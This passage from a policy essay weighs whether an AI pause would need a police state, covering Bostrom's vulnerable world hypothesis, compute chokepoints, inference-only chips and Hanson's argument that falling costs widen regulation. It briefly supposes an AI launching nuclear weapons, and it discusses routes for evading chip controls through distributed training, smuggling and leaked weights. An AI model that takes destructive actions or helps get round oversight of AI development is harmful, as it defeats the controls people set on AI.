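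Alexander sided with Manheim on tyranny and called it silly to worry about world dictatorship. In his view, global treaties usually go wrong because countries do not sign them or because they do not work. The failed protocol of 2001 fits this well. Many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expected them to stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers. He also observed that California has in practice banned most house building, which he thought people a century ago would have called impossible without a very competent police state.

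Barnett replied that the US Supreme Court had upheld zoning in 1926, so people a century ago could well have imagined a housing ban. He wrote that they would rightly have called it an intrusive expansion of government power. More importantly, a housing ban can have exceptions, whereas banning AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland.

Barnett's second point identifies the main weakness of the treaty precedents. All of these bans have been leaky, though most have still been worth having. The Foresight Institute's 99.99% argument rests on the premise that a single violation could be fatal. For anyone who accepts that premise, a ban would have to be nearly perfect, and the precedents show only that leaky bans are compatible with freedom. Governments have also rejected the more intrusive forms of inspection. According to Hughes, for example, neither the United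 States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear facilities in the strategic arms treaties of the early 1990s. No arms treaty has tested the degree of enforcement that the surveillance objection is about.

Joy wrote that the situation in 1945 had been simpler than the one he faced, because people could reasonably separate commercial from military nuclear work and could easily measure radioactivity. His precedents show that inspection need not lead to a police state when inspectors have something to find, but they are less helpful for knowledge held by someone working alone.

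### Surveillance without a ban

The surveillance objection assumes that people would be freer without a ban. Some of Joy's critics gave reasons to doubt this. In his essay rejecting broad relinquishment, Kurzweil listed other protections society would need, including "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations". He wanted this surveillance because he expected development to continue and some people to misuse the technology. He expected balancing privacy and protection to be a profound challenge, and mentioned two disputes of the time, over police access to encrypted messages and over Carnivore, the FBI's system for reading e-mail.

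Kurzweil did not say how much surveillance would be enough. He could have replied that the police would be looking for attacks, which is closer to ordinary policing than Joy's inspectors looking for research. That distinction holds for most crimes, but it nearly disappears for a designed plague, because the police would have to intervene while the attacker's work still looked like research.

In 2005, after scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus online, Joy and Kurzweil condemned the publication in the New York Times as a recipe for bioterrorism. They called for international agreements by scientific organisations to limit such publications. This was relinquishment in Joy's sense, since it meant withholding a particular piece of knowledge, and it was narrow enough for Kurzweil to support.

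Hughes went much further. He took Joy's fears seriously but thought technology bans "cannot and will not be implemented", and proposed worldwide regulation instead. He wrote that the monitoring would have to be even more invasive than the nuclear agency's, because dangerous biological and nanotechnology research can take place in very small facilities. He wanted highly automated global systems. Satellites might detect the heat of runaway nanomachines, an idea he took from Robert Freitas. Following the biologist George Church, he suggested that DNA synthesisers carry electronic locators, be designed not to make dangerous pathogens and be supplied only to approved laboratories. Intelligence services would monitor scientific publications for risky research, and national and international authorities would review some papers before publication. International agencies would enforce the rules with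 measures from economic sanctions to military force.

Hughes considered relinquishment unrealistic, but he proposed more surveillance than Joy had asked for. He acknowledged that his proposal raised grave questions about freedom, and that defenders of free markets would think it little better than a ban. He answered that free societies are easier to monitor. In his view, the main dangers come from secret military research and from groups hidden in closed countries, while trade unions, campaigners and independent experts in a democracy can investigate and raise the alarm. The Soviet biological programme supports this argument. His answer is less reassuring about how the satellites, locators and publication reviews would affect a free society that adopted them.

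Hughes thought the idea of a facility was "completely irrelevant" to AI, and that surveillance would therefore have to extend through the world's information networks. Supporters of a compute cap now rely on the opposite claim, that the most capable systems come from large data centers.

Bostrom turned the point into a general hypothesis in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

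- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

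Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output lasting more than a decade.

Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s and tries to keep it secret. His colleagues have little reason to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, but explaining it spreads the knowledge. If the US government then bans nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories, the excluded physicists wonder why, some of them work it out, and the secret gets out. After several cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries. They pay informers, raid homes and execute people on the spot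 for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because in the other one, law and order collapse.

A calculation with invented figures shows why he thinks partial policing would not be enough. Suppose *n* people can each cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability *q* of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With a hundred approved scientists and a *q* of one in a million, that is about 0.01%. With a million people and the same *q*, it is about 63%, and the police would have to stop 99 out of 100 attempts to reduce it to about 1%. The dispersion premise is that *n* becomes very large, and the calculation has no term for whether the research was legal.

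The argument from dispersion is hard to use against a ban, because if one success in a basement could cause irreparable harm, the state would have the same reason to watch basements whether GNR work was legal or banned. A ban might even require less watching, if it started early enough to keep *n* small.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis leaves two ways to avoid relying on surveillance. The first is defence. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when some technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, as Kurzweil expected. Without such a technology, the world might remain vulnerable permanently. The second is to deny that the urn of possible inventions contains a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom regards this as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is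 no black ball. He says his paper does not settle whether more surveillance or stronger global government would be desirable, because that also depends on other important considerations. The hypothesis also does not imply that civilisation is doomed.

He does not support a general form of Joy's relinquishment either. He calls it "exceedingly unpromising", because stopping all technological development would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere, and success would itself be a catastrophe. He suggests partial protections against particular dangers, such as background checks in some biological laboratories, licences for amateurs, and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own machine. Real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere would be needed only for a general ability to handle every black ball of this kind.

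Bostrom's paper therefore supports both sides. Barnett took his picture of a police state enforcing an AI pause from it, but Bostrom had imagined the compulsory cameras as a way to protect a world where people keep inventing things.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed another approach, shrinking the apocalyptic residual. He recommended deradicalising people, with an emphasis on opposing totalitarianism, and mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance. In the calculation above, halving *q* would reduce the yearly risk only from 63% to about 39%, so deradicalisation would not be enough by itself when a million people have the means. Conversely, if mass surveillance embittered people and doubled *q*, the police would have to stop 995 of every 1,000 attempts to keep the risk near 1%.

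Experience since 2000 supports the reply only modestly. Biotechnology has continued without a general ban, and governments have added controls. After the attacks of 2001, the United States expanded its monitoring for disease outbreaks, and the UN Security Council required every country to adopt measures to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. These measures are much less than Hughes wanted. No terrorist is known to have released a designed plague since 2000, although Kurzweil had expected the means to exist soon. Either the ability has spread more slowly than he and Joy feared, or very few people want to use it.

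It is also unclear how far the argument from easy nukes applies to AI. Bostrom distinguished it from cases in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something disastrous, as in an arms race. He imagined the builders of the first atomic bomb learning that a test had a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere. They would have wanted ten more years to study the question, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. A race between a few AI companies and two governments looks more like this than like a million people who could make bombs with batteries. The remedy would be an agreement among the racers, and continuing to develop AI would not by itself require anyone to watch the public. That changes if anyone can download powerful models, and the Washington Free Beacon reported in 2026 that Chinese hackers had already used an openly available model against Taiwanese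 government websites. Like Kurzweil, it relied on defence, and wanted American companies to get better at finding and fixing weaknesses.

Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, gave a different reason to think that continuing AI development could reduce people's freedom. He argued that AI systems may obey more reliably than humans do, so a ruler or company that has them would depend less on people who might refuse an order. Pope saw this concentration of power as the biggest threat from AI, but he did not conclude that governments should impose a pause. He feared regulation that would leave AI in the hands of a few supposedly safer companies, and preferred rules that help small laboratories catch up or that limit the uses of AI that concentrate power.

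Alexander thought a pause was unlikely to lead to a police state unless an AI did something terrible, such as launching nuclear weapons, and the world's governments overreacted. A pause that prevented such a disaster would also prevent a police state from arising in that way.

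## Why computing hardware is easier to police than genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were

Bill Joy wrote that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would be harder to control than the weapons of the twentieth century because they would "not require large facilities or rare raw materials". They would depend on knowledge rather than on a material like uranium, which has to be mined and refined.

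Joy included machine intelligence in that judgement, but so far he has been wrong about it. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at the Stargate data centre in Texas, which is larger than New York's Central Park, according to William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician whom Nautilus interviewed in October 2026.

Joy had helped design three microprocessor architectures, but he expected molecular electronics to replace transistors made by lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon with light, and to make immensely powerful computers common. If he had been right, the equipment for building machine intelligence might have become too widespread to police. But chipmakers still use lithography, and the most advanced lithography machines are so difficult to build that only one company makes them. Supporters of a compute cap rely heavily on there being a single supplier.

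### Four properties of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a scarce, observable input that a banned activity cannot do without, so that controlling the input controls the activity. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identified four properties that make compute easier to govern than anything else AI developers need:

- Compute is detectable. A large AI cluster contains tens of thousands of specialised chips, fills an industrial building, and needs permits, cooling and a great deal of electricity.
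- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that with a published research paper.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the capacity of the links between them.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, with one or a few companies dominating several of the steps.

They rated compute high on all four properties, and rated none of the other inputs they considered (data, algorithms and skilled people) high on any. To illustrate how hard it is to control an algorithm, they cited the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA encryption. They also thought civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit what a government may do to control skilled people.

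Much of the surveillance objection to relinquishment comes from Joy's proposal to limit knowledge, which a government can hardly enforce without watching people. Limits on chips are easier to enforce because a government can watch factories and warehouses instead.

The table below applies the four tests to AI chips, uranium and Joy's three fields. The ratings for AI chips come from Sastry and colleagues. The uranium ratings draw on their comparison of uranium with chips, and the GNR ratings draw on what Joy and his critics wrote at the time.

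| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | High: it is radioactive, and enriching it takes large plants | High: it is a physical material | High: by weight and level of enrichment | Medium: 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled equipment |
| Genetics, as seen in 2000 | Low: a routine laboratory might be enough | Medium: laboratories can lock up samples but not published gene sequences | Low: one organism can multiply | Low: many companies and universities |
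| Nanotechnology, as seen in 2000 | Low: the machines would be microscopic | Low: anyone could copy a design | Low: one machine could multiply | Unknown: there was no industry yet |
| Robotics and machine intelligence, as seen in 2000 | Low: mass-produced computers might be enough | Low: anyone could buy one | Medium: people can measure computing power, but nobody knew how much was dangerous | Low: many companies sold computers |
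| AI chips | High: large clusters fill data centres | High: the holder controls access | High: by number and speed | High: one maker of the most advanced lithography machines |

Genetics and nanotechnology score low on quantifiability because their products could replicate themselves. Inspectors can safely miss a gram of a country's enriched uranium, because nobody can make a bomb from a gram. But a single self-replicating organism might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so inspectors would have to find every one.

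The chip industry is extremely concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML was still the only maker in October 2026, when three researchers who favour using this chokepoint noted in Mint that it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be hard to smuggle.

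### The size of a training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An inspector would then be looking for about 145,000 chips.

1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster has to perform about 5.8 × 10^19 useful operations every second.
2. Dividing by 4 × 10^14 gives about 145,000 chips.
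3. At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, they draw about 200 megawatts (MW).

The assumed speed is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. This is reasonable because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. The assumed power use is probably too low. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kW for a system of eight H100s, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip, before networking, storage and cooling. If those raise the total to 1.7 kW per chip, the site needs about 250 MW.

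The assumed size of the run is realistic. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. At the speed assumed here, 100,000 chips would perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in four months and 6 × 10^26 in six. The real total may be higher, since newer chips are faster than the H100.

Few sites could host such a run. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres of more than 100 MW existed worldwide in 2023. There are more now, but inspectors could still list them all. An evader might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although as of early 2024 nobody had shown that this could work for an AI supercomputer.

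It is easier to locate a data centre than to find out what its chips are doing. Most large data centres do ordinary computing, and a satellite photograph does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions with an old one. Fithian responds that an evader would have to disguise the activity of more than 100,000 chips for months. He compares this to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection rather than the Mona Lisa alone.

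Much smaller training runs can still be dangerous. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. (The order is no longer in force.) By the arithmetic above, a 10^23 run needs only 29 chips for 100 days and about 40 kW, which a university department could supply. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took even less computation to train. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute cannot reliably reach such models. If a specialised model could help a small group design a plague, one of Joy's main fears, these controls would therefore offer little protection.

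Policing hardware also offers little protection once someone has trained a dangerous model and its weights, the numbers that make up the model, have leaked. Like the ideas Joy worried about, weights are easy to copy and almost impossible to take back. Someone who learns how to design a nuclear bomb still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, but someone who copies a model's weights can skip the step that needed an enormous cluster, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

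### How much of the objection is left

The dispersion premise, that anyone with common equipment could do the banned work, is false for frontier AI training today. Almost nobody can obtain 145,000 AI chips, and those who can are easy to identify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international chip registry that could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, each advanced chip could carry a unique digital identity.

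Much of this information already exists. Fithian pointed out that a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will tell the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. Gilder and Vigilante's 2001 argument also depended on the premise that the state cannot tell in advance who will attempt the work, but with computing hardware it can, from ordinary commercial records. This could change if falling costs or methods of spreading training across many sites mean that frontier training no longer needs so much hardware in one place.

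A registry works only if governments act on it, and their record with export controls is poor. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled restricted chip components before American controls took effect. It also reports that TSMC, the company whose dominance is supposed to make control easy, made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in violation of US rules. A die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip. Even at two dies per chip, three million dies would be enough for about ten times as many chips as the calculation requires, though each might do less work.

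China is also building its own supply chain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that American policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That puts Chinese output at no more than about half a million, which might be enough for a run like the one above. Fithian thinks the danger is smaller, because China still imports essential components and, by his account, has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Still, a cap that China refused to join would be hard to enforce. Tracking TSMC's customers more closely, however, would not require watching ordinary Chinese or American citizens.

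The inseparability premise, that dangerous and beneficial work use the same knowledge and tools, is weaker than it was in 2000 but still partly holds. With a limit on size, inspectors don't have to judge what a model is for, but they still have to tell training from other work, and the same chips do both. Amazon's cloud division has estimated that 90% of its machine-learning workload is inference, the running of finished models. Joy had said that verifying a ban is as difficult as telling forbidden activities from legitimate ones. That distinction is easier to make with uranium, because high enrichment narrows its likely uses, whereas a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Chips are also harder than uranium to detect at a border crossing because they are not radioactive.

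Inspectors may therefore need some information about what the chips are doing, and other people's private data and trade secrets pass through those chips. Sastry and colleagues consider the monitoring of computing work "likely unacceptably intrusive in the international context with current techniques". They hope that cryptographic methods can help, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which might let a developer show that a training run obeys the rules without revealing its details, but this needs more research. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing and consumer hardware from the controls. With that limit, the loss of privacy falls mainly on cloud companies and their customers. This loss is much closer to the conflict over proprietary information that Joy acknowledged than to cameras in people's homes.

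The central-power premise, that whoever enforces a worldwide ban could become a tyrant, is stronger for chips because their concentrated production makes them easy to withhold as well as to police. *Building the Pause Button*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, says that ASML's lithography machines have remote kill switches, intended mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded. It concludes that in some important ways the pause button already exists. Using the switches would not disable chips that customers already own, but it could stop the production of new advanced ones around the world. The campaigners find this encouraging, but it would alarm a critic who fears the enforcer's power.

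Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful companies might try to capture the regulator and that centralised power has often been used to suppress dissent. One idea they explore is to divide control, so that chips begin a very large job only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures. Nuclear weapons have similar locks, which need more than one authorised person to open them. Dividing control over chips would stop any party from going ahead alone, but it would also give each party a veto over technical progress.

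Their other safeguards include legal limits on what regulators may ask for, judicial review, whistleblower protection and a review of the rules at least once a year. A country with independent courts could adopt all of these, but it is less clear who would enforce them against an international authority backed by the world's strongest governments.

### Three proposals for using the chokepoint

Proposals for an AI pause use the chokepoint in different ways, and the differences affect how much anyone has to be watched. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, set out what they call a Compute Pause Button. It combines three kinds of control:

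- Technical controls change the hardware itself. A chip might have a built-in limit on its operations or need a licence to keep running, or it might be able to connect only to a fixed set of other chips.
- Traceability controls follow chips from the factory to the user, through a global registry and identity checks on buyers.
- Regulatory controls include export rules and limits on how many chips manufacturers may produce.

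Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to income tax, which employers withhold before paying wages and auditors check afterwards. Similarly, a cap inside the chip would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would look for the rest. If the cap worked, inspectors would need to see less of what developers were doing, which would reduce the loss of privacy. However, somebody would have to set the cap and hold the keys to it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the hardware controls are not ready.

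They mention 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster as possible thresholds. A rule that used only the cluster threshold would be easy to evade, because it would limit speed rather than total computation. A cluster of about 10,000 H100s has a tenth of the threshold speed, but at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, it could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to know how long a cluster had been working on one job as well as how large it was. A 10^25 FLOP run spread over 100 days would need only about 2,900 chips and 4 MW, so a cap at that level would cover far more sites than the calculation for 5 × 10^26 suggests.

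The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that no ban on AI could succeed, proposed an international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and verify the limits by tracking chips and checking their use. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime based on this draft. Countries would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres, where devices would check for forbidden training and tampering. Governments would track chip production so that new chips went only to these sites. They would also restrict research that could undermine the limits, but tracking chips cannot enforce that restriction.

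This regime would let people keep using existing AI systems, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If someone did create such a system, inspectors would also have to monitor inference, and governments would have to look for every cluster that could run a copy, however small, and have it moved to a monitored site. An agreement that started before then would need less surveillance, because governments could concentrate on large clusters.

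In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", the switch to inference-only chips that Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, described to Nautilus. These chips restrict certain operations that training needs. Some versions would have an approved model's weights built into the circuits, so they could not be used for training, which consists of adjusting those weights.

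This proposal deals with inseparability more directly than the others do. Once the old chips were gone, inspectors would no longer have to check what a data centre was computing, because its hardware would be of no practical use for training new frontier models. They would mainly have to watch the factories. The transition would be more intrusive, because governments would need a census of existing chips and some way to verify that nobody was using them for training. Fithian said the verification tools would probably take some time to become reliable.

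The Mint article, by three researchers, lists other difficulties. Detecting one person training a small model on a single computer may be impossible, though the researchers think this matters little for frontier AI. The companies that own the last approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. To keep some research going, the researchers suggest "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where scientists could use training-capable chips for declared work. Whoever governed the preserves would decide who could do advanced AI research. The hardwired pause may require the least surveillance of the three approaches while still giving a few people a great deal of power.

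### The chokepoints of 2000

The idea of making hardware that lacks one dangerous ability is older than AI pauses. Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture for nanotechnology applied it by making self-copying machines depend on a central server for their instructions. If the operator stopped transmitting, the machines would stop copying themselves. GNR could therefore have had a chokepoint, but engineers would have had to design it in.

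Merkle's design restrains only the machines whose builders adopt it, and a terrorist could put the instructions back in. An inference-only chip has the same weakness in principle, since an engineer who can make one could presumably also make a chip that trains models. But almost nobody can make an advanced chip of either kind, so governments could impose the safer design through a few factories. If molecular manufacturing had needed equipment as rare as ASML's, governments might have been able to impose Merkle's design in much the same way.

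After Joy wrote, companies that make DNA to order became a partial chokepoint for genetics. Many biologists buy the DNA they need from these companies. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook in New York reported building a working poliovirus from DNA fragments bought by mail order. The virus's genetic sequence was public, which confirmed part of Joy's fear, but the work also showed that someone with the sequence might still depend on a supplier. In 2009 several large DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. The US government issued voluntary screening guidelines the following year.

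Screening DNA orders weakens the dispersion premise for genetics without much intrusion, because companies examine only the orders they receive. It is still a weaker chokepoint than AI chips. Some companies do not screen, a buyer can divide an order among several suppliers, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA. Inspectors also have fewer chances to catch a violation, since someone making a virus may need only a few orders to get through, while a developer evading chip controls would have to obtain about 145,000 chips for the training run described above.

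## Whether the hardware limit can stay narrow

A government that polices AI chips can leave almost everyone alone as long as a frontier training run needs about 145,000 of them. In September 2026 the economist Robin Hanson argued that this would not last, because AI of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Regulators who held to a constant standard would have to cover more and more hardware, and eventually perhaps most software. Some supporters of a ban accept much of this argument. Yudkowsky wanted his ceiling on training to fall each year for the same reason, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have estimated how fast such a limit would have to tighten.

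### Hanson's argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the last four years. (Hanson gives a range of three to thirty.)
2. The number of countries, companies and other organisations that can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI is therefore rising fast.
3. Regulators who want to keep controlling AI of a given power have to cover all of them. At first they might need to monitor only specialised chips and data centres, but soon people could use other kinds of computer too.
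4. No natural line divides AI from other software, so the rules could come to cover most software.
5. Because the people to be regulated would live in many countries, enforcement would take something like a world government.

Hanson added that regulatory agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology and public opinion do not change. He also thought the word "pause" was misleading, because nobody seemed close to a dramatic advance in controlling AI, so regulators could stay worried for a very long time.

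Hanson considered one solution, to regulate only the most powerful systems of the day and relax the rules for any given level of ability over time. That might make sense if the strongest systems could restrain the weaker ones. But a pause holds back the strongest systems, and as costs fell, more people would be able to build something at the forbidden level. Even rules that only covered who may build the strongest systems would require authority over many countries, and Hanson pointed out that existing global regulators can do little more than scold or nudge.

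The step from hardware to software is the weakest. A cap on training limits computation, and spreadsheets and word processors do not train anything. But the line is hard to draw. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft that MIRI published, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. They also found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they count the computing speed of any cluster that could train or run AI, whatever its owner bought it for.

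Whether a ban would require a world government depends on how many countries could break it. Scher and colleagues agree with Hanson that a halt has to extend to all countries, and they think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly all the others with benefits and, where necessary, sanctions. Governments have kept nuclear weapons fairly rare without a world government, but the cost of enriching uranium has not fallen tenfold every year.

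### Running a model and training one

Hanson's tenfold figure is about the cost of running a model, while a compute cap limits training, and running costs and training compute can change separately. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares two models from the Chinese Qwen family released about seven and a half months apart. The later model took roughly a tenth of the computation to train and did better on tests, but it cost more to run because it produced far more text while working out its answers.

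Running costs also fall for reasons that don't help someone training a model in secret. Gundlach and colleagues, whom the same post cites, found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, which fits Hanson's estimate. Part of this drop came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. After allowing for both, they estimated that efficiency improved about threefold a year.

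For training, the usual starting point is a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of about three each year. They looked only at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. MIRI's author used models from 2023 to 2025 and included improvements from later stages. For each level of ability, the author tracked the least compute any developer had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell. One average across the levels was a factor of about 60 a year, and the median was 16. The author's overall estimate was 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

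That interval is very wide, and the underlying results vary even more, from twofold at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable, and that newer models may score well partly because developers tune them to the tests. The critic still expected a fall of about thirteenfold over the following year for one level, and agreed that threefold was too low. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, almost all the evidence points to a severalfold fall each year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

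### How many years the limit would last

Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. For a training run that now needs 145,000 chips to fit on 16, the computing power it requires would have to fall about 9,000-fold. At a tenfold fall each year, that would take about four years.

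Enforcement could become difficult well before then. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. The table shows how many years until the same run would fit on clusters of various sizes. The 6× row represents Epoch AI's "several times", and the 60× row uses MIRI's highest headline figure.

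| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 16 chips | 1 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.4 years | 4.5 years | 8.3 years | 10.8 years |
| 6× | 1.5 years | 2.8 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 10× | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | 4.0 years | 5.2 years |
| 60× | 0.7 years | 1.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |

These figures depend on progress continuing at its past rate under a ban. That is the most doubtful assumption, and the one that supporters of a ban most want to make false. The figures also extrapolate rates that researchers measured over a few years to a much longer period. They hold the run at 100 days and chip speed at its present level, and don't account for the possibility that 16 chips would be fast enough but have too little memory.

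The table shows when someone could cheaply reproduce a model like today's best, but most proposals for a pause would let people go on using those models. The ban has to prevent more capable ones. If a dangerous model needed a hundred times as much compute as the run in the table, that would add about four years at 3× and two years at 10×. The high rates also might not apply, because they measure catching up, which is easier than going first. Later developers know that the thing can be done and can train on the earlier model's output. Hanson's argument does not account for this difference between matching a model and surpassing it, which gives a ban more time than the table suggests.

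Scher and colleagues do not want to rely on that extra time. Because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, they would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the run in the table. They accept the expansion argument almost in full. They write that at threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor also falls by two-thirds each year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be morally undesirable to try.

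### Scattered training, hidden chips and downloaded models

A developer who cannot gather 145,000 chips in one place might spread them over many. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which a developer uses several clusters, from decentralised training, in which volunteers or other contributors supply the hardware. New algorithms make both more practical by reducing how much the chips have to communicate. Kryś and colleagues warn that such training would be harder to detect and shut down, and that developers could divide their hardware to stay under a legal threshold.

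In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of MIRI used published experiments to simulate training spread across groups of chips, each too small to require registration. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers, he found that a developer could pass 10^26 FLOP this way with less than $4 billion of hardware. A government or a very large company might be able to afford that, but few others could. The result comes from a simulation, and nobody has shown that such an operation could stay secret.

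Scattering chips across small sites and using better algorithms would help an evader more together than separately. If slow connections between sites did not reduce efficiency, the run of 145,000 chips would need about 9,000 sites of 16 chips each, and somebody would probably reveal it. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, the same run would need only about 90 sites after two years. Evasion may therefore become practical sooner than the timetable above implies, since an evader need not wait until everything fits at one site.

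*The Closing Window* suggests several countermeasures. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the permitted size, which would make tracking more intrusive. They could also direct intelligence agencies to look for illegal networks, or ask internet providers to watch for data transfer patterns typical of training. Watching traffic patterns is much less intrusive than reading messages, but it would be the first of these measures to involve the internet connections of people who own no AI chips. MIRI has already expanded its proposed monitoring slightly by widening its definition of a monitored cluster about five months after publishing the draft, as its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains.

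Chips already sold are another weakness. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but a ban can fail even if inspectors find nearly all of it, because its success depends on the absolute number of chips they miss. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they lack the sales and tax records that make other chips easy to trace. Governments may also hide chips. A state that expects a ban might stockpile hardware beforehand, and most states would hesitate to let foreign inspectors into military data centres.

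Each leak becomes more serious as training runs need fewer chips. The dies that TSMC made for Chinese AI efforts are enough for about 1.5 million chips. If those chips were as fast as H100s, the run in the table would need around 1,450 of them after two years of tenfold progress, or about one in a thousand. A customs service could stop 99% of smuggling, which is very good by ordinary standards, and might still let through enough chips for the run.

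Finally, anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and had openly released many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using these models. They would instead forbid further training on them above 10^23 FLOP. The weights of the largest open models need about one terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could hold one.

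Scher and colleagues can tolerate this only while no such model is catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous one were released, the hardware limit would expand to every computer able to run it. This would be the widest expansion of all, and it could happen in a single day.

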